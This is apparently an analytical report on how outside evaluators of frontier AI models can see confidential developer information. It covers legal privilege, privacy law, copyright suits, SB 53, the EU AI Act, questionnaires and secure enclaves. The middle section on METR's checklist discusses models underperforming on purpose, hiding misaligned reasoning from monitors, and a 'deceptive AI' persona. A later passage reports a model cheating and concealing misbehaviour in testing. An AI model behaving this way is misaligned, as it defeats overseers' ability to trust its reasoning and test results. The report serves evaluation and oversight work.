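*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how much outsiders can assess from public evidence. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the very specialised experts a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. The review agrees that this is likely, but finds that the conclusion depends heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed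 help with chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more.

The reviewers call it highly concerning that Anthropic didn't ask outsiders to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it did so for other risks. They want an assessor to have all the non-public data behind the decision, and answers to follow-up questions. This is a fair request for the parts of the data that contain dangerous biology. But Anthropic could settle some of their doubts in public, without helping anyone build a weapon, by stating exactly how many experts took part and how the model's score changes with a larger budget.

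## Legal exposure and the confidentiality rules in AI law

A developer's lawyers may advise against showing an evaluator a document even if it contains no trade secrets and nothing dangerous. The document might contain customers' conversations, which privacy law and the developer's own promises protect, or describe data that a supplier provided on condition of secrecy. It might record legal advice, which could lose its protection in court once an outsider has read it. It might also help a regulator investigating the developer or someone suing it.

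Developers have said little in public about most of these worries. OpenAI's September 2026 principles require access to stay within legal limits but don't specify those limits. Anthropic has named customer data and legally privileged information as limits on its arrangement with METR. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It gave a commercial reason, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

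The idea that developers fear lawsuits or embarrassment comes mainly from commentators. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) claims that few companies let outside researchers test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". This is the researchers' interpretation of the companies' motives. It is plausible, since a company would be unlikely to admit keeping evidence from plaintiffs, but it doesn't show how often such fears determine whether a company grants access. The idea that developers worry about their contracts with suppliers is also an inference, based on the fact that they license some of their data.

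### Customer data

Evaluators sometimes need to know how people use a model. For example, an evaluator can learn more about whether users have got past a safeguard from real conversations than from a test. But those conversations may include medical questions, business plans and details about people who have never used the product.

Privacy law restricts this kind of sharing without banning it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must keep the data "limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It may hire another organisation to process data on its behalf, but that organisation must follow its instructions, which is awkward for an evaluator that is supposed to choose its own questions and methods. The law might instead treat the evaluator as responsible for the data in its own right, and the developer would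 then need a legal basis for handing the data over.

The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but long conversations are hard to anonymise. If a user has mentioned her job, town and illness, those details can identify her even without her name.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their own privacy promises. Developers have made strong promises to business customers in particular. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that will store business customers' data in cloud infrastructure those customers control. An evaluator investigating misuse of a business account might have to ask the customer for the records, because Anthropic wouldn't hold them.

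Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic let METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford study consumers' conversations without receiving the raw transcripts. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The pilot left out business customers and programmers who use Claude through its API.

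This works well for questions such as how often people use Claude for a certain kind of task, but less well for investigating a single incident, where the evaluator may need to read exactly what the user asked and what the model did.

Privacy is a weak reason to withhold most of the other material evaluators ask for. Traces from an evaluator's own tests and descriptions of how the developer calculated rewards don't contain customer conversations. Training data is a partial exception, because some developers train on conversations from users who have agreed to it.

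### How showing a document can waive privilege

Attorney-client privilege normally prevents a court from ordering a client to reveal what it told its lawyer in confidence to get legal advice, or what the lawyer replied. Without this protection, clients might hide damaging facts from their own lawyers.

Suppose an engineer discovers that a safety filter has been off for two months. The company asks its lawyers whether it has to tell anyone, and they reply with a memo, which is privileged. If the company chooses to show the memo to an evaluator, a US court would probably find that it had waived the privilege by sharing confidential legal advice with an outsider. A non-disclosure agreement usually doesn't prevent this. If a customer later sued over the filter and asked for the memo, the company could no longer refuse on grounds of privilege. The court might also order it to hand over other legal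 advice on the same subject.

Most federal appeals courts have rejected selective waiver, the idea that a company can show privileged documents to one outsider and still withhold them from others. In *United States v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (1997), the university had given documents to a Defense Department agency that audited its contracts. The tax authorities then asked for the same documents, and the court held that MIT had waived the privilege by showing them to the auditors. MIT's position was similar to that of a developer with an evaluator, because the auditors had a legitimate reason to see the documents and MIT hadn't published them.

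Privilege is waived when the outsider sees the document, so a right to redact privileged passages from the evaluator's report comes too late. Accounts of METR's access at Anthropic differ on how privileged information is handled. CNA reported that it was off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists it among the material Anthropic can redact from METR's publications. Both may be true, but only the limit on access would protect the privilege.

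Privilege covers communications, not the facts they discuss, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). In the example above, the company could tell an evaluator that the filter was off, for how long and on which accounts, without showing the memo. It could also hand over the engineer's original log files, since later sending them to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged.

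Withholding privileged material from an evaluator therefore needn't do much harm if the developer answers factual questions. It would do more harm if the developer ran its ordinary safety work through its legal department and then claimed that all of it was privileged. Courts are wary of such claims, but an evaluator can't ask a judge to review them during a two-week evaluation.

### Why work product is harder to lose

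A separate rule protects work product, which is material that a party or its representative prepares because it expects a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on the weak points of a case. The rule exists to stop one side from taking advantage of the other's preparation, so a company usually loses the protection only if it gives the material to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to get.

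Companies can therefore share work product somewhat more freely. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), Dow Chemical had shown its accountants a legal analysis of a possible tax dispute. The appeals court found that Dow hadn't waived work-product protection, because the accountants weren't a potential opponent and Dow could reasonably expect them to keep the analysis confidential.

An evaluator that has signed a non-disclosure agreement is in a similar position to Dow's accountants, but one that keeps the right to publish its findings might be more likely to pass information to an opponent. In any case, the rule doesn't cover most of what evaluators want, because developers run tests and keep training records to build models, and would do so even if nobody ever sued them.

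### Hiring an evaluator through a lawyer

A developer could try to protect an evaluation under attorney-client privilege by having its lawyers hire the evaluator. American lawyers call this a Kovel arrangement, after Louis Kovel, an accountant who worked for a law firm. A judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt because he refused to tell a grand jury about his dealings with one of the firm's clients. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court threw out that judgment. It compared an accountant who explains a client's affairs to a lawyer with a foreign-language interpreter. The privilege extends to the helper if the lawyer needs the help to give legal advice, but not if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

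Under this arrangement, the developer's lawyers would sign the contract, choose the questions and receive the report. The evaluator would help the lawyers understand, for example, whether a model's behaviour had broken a law. The developer could then show the evaluator sensitive documents with less fear of waiving legal privilege.

This protection would take away much of the evaluator's independence. The developer would decide whether anyone else saw the report, and would give up the privilege by publishing it. The arrangement makes sense when a developer wants private advice after an incident, but little sense for an evaluation meant to inform the public, because the public wants the evaluator's own judgement.

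### The Capital One report

Involving a lawyer doesn't always keep a report confidential. After a hacker stole Capital One's data on about 100 million Americans, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to give its customers' lawyers an outside report on the breach (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020).

Mandiant, a security firm that Capital One had kept on contract since 2015 to respond to incidents, wrote the report. In July 2019 the bank confirmed the breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank, the law firm and Mandiant then signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would provide the same services it had already agreed to provide, but would take directions from the lawyers and send them its report. Capital One paid for this work first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then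 from its cybersecurity budget. It later relabelled those payments as legal expenses.

To protect Mandiant's report as work product, Capital One had to show that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and that Mandiant wouldn't have written substantially the same report without that prospect. A lawsuit was obviously likely, but Capital One failed the second requirement. Judge Anthony Trenga found that the bank had merely arranged to receive through its lawyers what it had already contracted to receive directly.

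The number of readers also counted against Capital One. About 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant had received the report. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* notes that the magistrate judge who first heard the matter took this as a sign that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory purposes, not as an automatic waiver. Trenga agreed with this reasoning and left the question of waiver undecided.

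Other companies have kept similar reports secret. Target ran a separate, unprivileged investigation into how its breach happened, and Experian kept the full Mandiant report from its own incident team. Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a security firm on contract. Trenga replied that they could use a different firm, team or scope of work for the legal investigation.

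A developer that regularly hires an evaluator to test new models would probably struggle, as Capital One did, to keep the reports from plaintiffs. If the developer needs the tests to decide whether to release a model, a court is unlikely to accept that it commissioned them because of a lawsuit, even if the reports are addressed to its lawyers. The developer should therefore assume that plaintiffs may one day read a routine evaluation. However, the Capital One ruling didn't make the report public. The plaintiffs received it under a protective order, which restricts who may see it.

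### Documents that plaintiffs or regulators could demand

A critical evaluation can be useful evidence in a lawsuit against a developer. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. In a case like this, an evaluator's email complaining about a lack of time could support the plaintiffs' claim, and a report that identified a danger before release could help them show that the company knew about it.

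Plaintiffs can subpoena such documents directly from the evaluator. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and a private non-disclosure agreement doesn't override it. The evaluator can ask the court to narrow the demand or keep the documents sealed, but a small nonprofit may struggle to pay for lawyers.

Refusing an evaluator does little to keep existing records from plaintiffs, who can ask the developer for internal test results that show a problem whether or not an evaluator has read them. An evaluation adds legal exposure mostly by creating new documents, such as the evaluator's questions, the developer's written answers and the final report. Letting an evaluator only read existing records produces few of these. The evaluation may also help the developer if it has to convince a court that it was careful.

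Fear of creating evidence is an understandable but bad basis for deciding what an evaluator sees. The fear is strongest when the developer expects the evaluator to find something seriously wrong, which is also when other people most need the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection ("safe harbors") for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established good practice. They rightly want to avoid a gap in liability. If a law banned plaintiffs from using any evaluation in court, a developer could use evaluations to keep damaging findings out of lawsuits brought by people its product had harmed.

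### Why copyright suits make developers cautious about data

Authors, publishers and newspapers have sued most of the large developers for copying their work to train models. US law lets a court award $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 infringed books, the total would be at least $375 million and could reach $75 billion.

In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of a model on books was fair use, which the law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Because the source of the books mattered as well as their use, a list of where a developer got its data could be used as evidence against it in a very costly lawsuit.

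Developers' public descriptions of their training data tend to be vague. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the data behind Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. The description doesn't identify the publishers or datasets within these categories. Such vagueness helps a developer in a copyright suit, but it also protects trade secrets, so it doesn't prove that developers are vague because of lawsuits.

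Evaluators rarely need the information that copyright holders want. To find out whether a model had seen the answers to a virology test, an evaluator has to know whether certain questions were in the training data. The developer could answer that without disclosing which books it trained on or whether it paid for its data. But an evaluator who browses the data freely might come across evidence of copyright infringement, such as pirated novels.

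### How opposing experts have inspected training data

Courts have had to let copyright holders search training data without letting them take it away. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on rules for such a search. The authors' lawyers and experts would examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They would have to show identification, sign a visitor log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their own computers and phones outside. They could take notes but couldn't copy training data into them.

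The *New York Times*, which is also suing OpenAI, used two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up to search for its articles. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the search results. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, so the lawyers couldn't use it to trace where the copied articles had gone. They had spent more than 150 hours on the search and had to repeat part of it. They said they had no reason to think OpenAI had erased the data on purpose, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested.

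These cases make it hard to argue that no outsider can safely inspect a developer's training data. OpenAI gave access to people whose clients were suing it for money. An evaluator has a less hostile interest and could work under the same physical controls. But the erased files show that an inspector who works on the developer's machines depends on the developer to keep them running. Losing two days would seriously disrupt a five-day evaluation, so the access agreement should require backups and an extension if the equipment fails.

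Courts have also ordered developers to produce customers' data. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to remove identifying details from 20 million ChatGPT conversations and give them to the *Times* and other plaintiffs. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds, but the court considered removing those details, together with a protective order, sufficient to protect users' privacy.

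A developer could reasonably reply that court-ordered inspection has safeguards that voluntary evaluation lacks. A judge can punish an expert who breaks a protective order, while a developer whose evaluator breaks a contract has to sue. The court's order also gives the developer a legal basis for handing over personal data. And a federal judge can declare in advance that disclosing a document in the lawsuit won't waive privilege in that case or in others, whereas a contract between a developer and an evaluator can't bind third parties in that way.

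Legally required access also has advantages for the inspector. The plaintiffs choose their own experts and can ask the judge to enforce their access, whereas a developer usually chooses its evaluators and can end a voluntary evaluation. But experts in a copyright suit may search only for evidence relevant to the claims. If they noticed that the data contained instructions for growing a virus, the protective order would probably prevent them from telling anyone else.

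### Contracts with data suppliers

A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer may insist on keeping the price, the contents or even the deal itself secret. The developer could then breach the contract by showing the archive to an evaluator, even if the evaluator never repeats what she saw. Companies that employ people to write training examples might impose similar terms.

This problem is narrower than the others and easier to solve. Commercial contracts often let each side show confidential information to its lawyers and auditors, and a developer could add safety evaluators to that list when it signs or renews a licence. For older contracts, it could ask the supplier's permission or describe the material without identifying the supplier.

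### What California lets developers withhold

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

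A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns permit, it must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", which gives readers some idea of what is missing. For example, it could state that it had removed two paragraphs on how it detects misuse because attackers could exploit them. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

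These grounds apply to publication, not to the summaries for the state, though a summary can leave out a lot without formal redaction. The law exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests, and requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to internal-use reports to staff who need the information.

SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right to see a developer's information. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks and summarise how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model, but they don't have to hire any. The law's redaction clause, however, doesn't give a developer a reason to withhold information from an evaluator who has promised to keep it secret.

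Other provisions affect evaluators indirectly. Letting an outsider use a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so early access doesn't trigger the duty to publish a report. The law also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it could apply to a false answer on an evaluator's checklist, which would make the developer's answers a little more trustworthy.

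SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to silence any "covered employee" who reports a serious danger to the authorities. It defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but doesn't specify who the employer must be. An evaluator's staff might argue that they qualify, but a court could decide that the law protects only people who work for the developer.

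### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed it in June 2025 and have since amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The June 2025 version would have let a large developer publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" to protect, for example, trade secrets, public safety and the privacy of employees or customers. State officials could have asked for a fuller copy, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". A developer could therefore have redacted a trade secret from the public copy on those grounds, but not from the state's.

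Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which SB 53 doesn't require. The value of any compulsory audit depends on what the developer may redact. An auditor can still reach a conclusion from the full evidence if the developer may redact only the published report, but could end up no better informed than the public if the developer may also redact what the auditor reads.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers to demand information. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for documents. In some circumstances, it can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". Developers that refuse risk a fine.

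The act protects confidential information by restricting what recipients do with it. Under Article 78, the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the act must "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks", including trade secrets and source code. A developer therefore can't refuse a valid request from the Commission merely because the answer contains a trade secret. But Article 78 doesn't entitle the public to the answer, and it doesn't clearly cover a private evaluator hired by the developer, so the developer and evaluator still need a contract.

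The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to involve independent outside evaluators in testing their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The companies give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports unredacted, but the summaries they publish may leave out information that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

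| Law or code | Withholding from the public | Withholding from the regulator | Withholding from an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Allowed on listed grounds, with an explanation | Redaction clause doesn't apply, but the state receives only summaries | No right of access, and no ground for refusal |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Allowed as "appropriate redactions" | Allowed only where federal law requires it | Redaction rules concern only the public and the state |
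| EU AI Act | Article 78 keeps what officials receive confidential | Trade secrecy isn't a ground for refusal | Experts the Commission appoints can get access |
| EU Code of Practice | Allowed in published summaries | Reports go to the AI Office unredacted | Signatories promise appropriate access |

Of these rules, the Code's promise of appropriate access comes closest to settling what a hired evaluator may see, but the Code doesn't define that access in detail. A developer could sign the Code, let an evaluator query the model for 20 business days and still refuse to say whether the developer had scored the reasoning traces. The evaluator could argue that this access wasn't appropriate, but only the AI Office could pursue the objection.

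## Answers and computed results in place of the material itself

An evaluator who asks for a developer's training code usually wants a fact that the code would reveal. If the developer can supply the fact without the code, the evaluator never holds anything a competitor would pay much for. The developer's staff can look the fact up and report it, or the two sides can agree on a program that computes it from the private material and releases only the result. The reliability of the result then depends on the staff who reported it, or on the program and the data it ran on.

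### Turning assumptions into statements

METR first used its assurance checklist on GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR presented the checklist as an advance in method but warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable. The public report on GPT-5 leaves out some of the checklist's wording, as Sato explained. METR included a similar list that October in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the report under review, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe.

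The list has ten statements, one of them in four parts. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR chose statements that it expected its assessment to depend on. For example, clean reasoning traces are weak evidence if training taught the model to leave its plans out, so METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had never directly penalised the model for reasoning about scheming, deception or other misaligned behaviour.

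| What the evaluator assumes | What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | If Anthropic can't confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A model with clean traces has nothing to hide | Training never penalised the model for misaligned thoughts in its traces | Clean traces are much weaker evidence |
| The model has to write out any long reasoning | It doesn't do especially large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next | It might plan without writing anything down |
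| A low score means a lack of ability | Nobody saw the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and monitoring was running that should have caught it | The model may have chosen to do badly |

The clause about monitoring matters because a company that never looked for deliberate underperformance could truthfully say it had never seen any. Another statement on the list is a catch-all, which required Anthropic to confirm that it knew of nothing else researchers would consider essential for estimating how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. This makes the developer responsible for volunteering problems METR hadn't thought of, but it works only if the staff who fill in the list recognise those problems.

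An answer can change an evaluator's conclusion a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator begins with a 10% suspicion that a model underperforms on purpose. If training left the traces alone, the tests would expose such a model 95% of the time. If training penalised suspicious remarks, they would expose it only 30% of the time. Suppose also that an honest model never looks suspicious, and that the tests find nothing. If training left the traces alone, the suspicion falls to

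(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) = 0.6%

If training penalised the traces, the same calculation with 0.70 in place of 0.05 gives 7.2%. Now suppose the developer says it never penalised the traces, and suppose one such answer in five is wrong. The suspicion is then 2.0%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the chance that the answer is wrong. The evaluator would probably gain more from checking the answer than from collecting more clean traces.

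### How Anthropic corrected an answer

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Training pressure means any reward or penalty that depends on what the model writes while it reasons. METR asked for more detail. Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its risk report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

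The correction affected one of the report's main arguments. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, partly because the model would have to work out how to hide its motives without writing anything down. METR objected that the model might have simply learned in training not to mention misaligned goals. METR thought this especially plausible if there had been pressure to hide such reasoning, and Anthropic had said in its private answers that there had been limited pressure of this kind. METR classed this as a significant issue and only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic's claim.

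METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. The same correction could be more serious for a model whose developer can't cite limited capabilities as a reason to think the risk is low.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR doesn't explain the first answer, but whoever fills in a checklist may not know what every grading program reads. "Negligible" is a judgement, and the developer made it before the evaluator had seen any figures. An evaluator could instead ask at which stages a grader saw the traces and what share of the training attempts this affected. The developer would have to look up the figures, and the evaluator could decide whether they were negligible.

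The follow-up question took little effort, but METR needed time to ask it and Anthropic needed time to investigate. The review was published ten weeks after it began. If METR had had only a week, like the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it might have relied on the first answer.

METR asked for more detail on four other subjects as well:

- It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and Anthropic supplied evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but decided after talking to Anthropic's researchers that the examples were too unlike what the monitors looked for.
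- It asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it. Anthropic again supplied evidence.
- It asked how Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective compute between models, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic first gave a little information about its method and later gave more. METR couldn't directly verify the estimates.
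- It asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports that it was breaking its safety policy in ways related to sabotage.

The written answer to the compute question gave METR the estimate and some information about the method behind it. That was enough to judge whether the figure was plausible, but METR would have needed the training records to confirm it.

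### Later questionnaires

METR still relies on such answers but combines them with other evidence. For its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it needed to know whether monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. This statement would be weak evidence by itself, because training could have encouraged legible-looking reasoning unintentionally.

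METR also had information about each model's architecture, which showed that the most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. It tested models on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning could be. A model that does much worse without written reasoning probably needs it for hard tasks, whatever the company says about training.

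OpenAI supplied updated answers to the same questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June. The model's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt. METR (2026) found this reassuring in one respect, because worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. This argument depends partly on OpenAI not having trained against the chain of thought, which METR listed as one of the company's good practices. METR could hardly have established from testing the model that OpenAI had followed this practice.

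### Interviews with employees

After reading Anthropic's answers to the 2025 checklist, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. If an employee described the training in the same way, that would provide some independent support for the answers. Anthropic used its internal chat system to invite volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations.

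METR had interviewed only one employee when it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the employee's beliefs and Anthropic's answers. This is weak evidence about a list of ten statements, since few employees would know enough to speak about all of them.

Interviews are better at exposing lies than honest mistakes. If everyone at a company wrongly believes that the training pressure was negligible, everyone interviewed will say so. An evaluator is more likely to find the mistake by asking the engineers who wrote the grading programs what text each program received, without mentioning the company's conclusion.

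METR also asked Anthropic to make the completed checklist available to its employees, so that anyone who spotted an error could report it. This makes the employee interviews less useful as an independent check, because those interviewed may have already read the answers. Holding the interviews first would solve this.

### Questions that a program can answer

A program can answer some questions more reliably than an employee can, such as whether the training data contains a particular text. OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, software for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the basic procedure, in which a researcher proposes a question, the owner of the data approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

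In 2023 the French video site Dailymotion used PySyft to let outside researchers study its recommendations. The researchers wrote their program using mock data, which had the same format as the real records but invented contents. Dailymotion read the program and ran it on the real records. Without ever seeing those records, the researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

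OpenMined later tried the method on training data with EleutherAI, a group that builds and studies language models. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents. The evaluator searched it for mentions of three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents the search flagged and gave the evaluator only a summary.

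The search worked better for some subjects than others. For *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, it found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of those it flagged were relevant. For influenza it found only 57%, and about four in five of the documents it flagged were false alarms. The search may be good enough to show that a subject appears in the data, because it has to find only one document, but it is much less useful for showing that the subject is absent. If a dataset contained a single dangerous document and the search had a 57% chance of finding it, the evaluator would get a false all-clear 43% of the time.

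An evaluator who could browse the data would notice if the search missed documents because they used an abbreviation or a product name. An evaluator who receives only totals has to test the program on similar data beforehand to catch such errors. The evaluator also has to trust the developer to run the right program on the right data, and EleutherAI lists honest reporting of the results as a problem for future work.

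### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave deals with part of that problem, because its hardware can prove which program ran. It also lets an evaluator bring private material of its own. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure along these lines:

1. One side rents a machine with suitable chips from a cloud company and starts the agreed software. This gives it no special power over the evaluation, except that it can switch the machine off.
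2. As the software loads, the processor computes a hash of each layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs these hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Engineers call the signed report an attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also sends the machine a random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
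4. If the two sides need to fit their programs together, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test questions.
5. Each side uploads its code and private material over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Each reads the other's code, and the machine runs it only after both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to the people the two sides have chosen. It then shuts down. Throughout, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at the end.

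The attestation proves which program ran, but somebody still has to read the program to check whether it is safe. If both sides approved code that printed all the test questions, the enclave would print them. The developer also has to consider how much the program outputs, because millions of numbers could reveal part of the model, while a single average score would reveal very little.

The code itself may contain secrets, such as how a developer runs its model efficiently. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include ordinary arithmetic but nothing that sends data over the network. An evaluator could then be fairly confident that the hidden code wasn't copying her questions, without knowing exactly what it calculated.

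Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer to keep its keys safe, and trust the cloud company and the manufacturer not to conspire against them. Earlier enclaves also had flaws that let attackers work out secrets indirectly, for example from how long a calculation took.

### The trials in 2024 and 2026

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Neither side risked any secrets, because Anthropic used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of one of its own, and the institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI, in Microsoft's cloud.

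With everyone on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The test used five questions and a model with no secrets, so a real evaluation involving lawyers and security staff would presumably take far longer.

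The trial also revealed the model's full architecture to the institute's researcher. This didn't matter with GPT-2, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) rightly treats it as a significant limitation. With a proprietary model, the trial would have disclosed information that Anthropic now withholds even from the METR staff in its offices.

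In August 2026 Google announced the first trial in which both sides had real secrets, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Two evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

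Trask and colleagues give a fuller account in *Double Blind Evals*. The AVERI test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, and they don't report measuring it themselves or give the model's scores. Their paper is evidence that the organisations could complete such an evaluation, but it comes from people at Google, OpenMined and the other participants, who all have an interest in the evaluation's success.

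The protection also had gaps. Google's software for running the model contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders couldn't check the hashes by rebuilding the enclave's operating system exactly from its public source code, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

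Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave. It had little reason to worry about its weights, because they stayed on its own infrastructure. AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require, but it was still better protected than if it had sent its prompts through Google's ordinary interface. An independent cloud company and verification service would make the next trial more convincing.

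Larger models will be harder to test this way. The H100 in the trial had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips before allowing for working memory. The chips would have to exchange data securely, and an attacker might learn something about the model from the timing of those exchanges. Trask and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

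Beers and Toner concluded in early 2025 that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. That was premature, because the only enclave trial with a frontier developer at the time had used GPT-2 and five questions. The Gemini trial has since made the conclusion more reasonable, at least for tests that consist of sending prompts to a model and scoring the replies. But the developer can still reject any program it doesn't like, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislators may have to require companies to approve important research.

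### Why evaluators need privacy too

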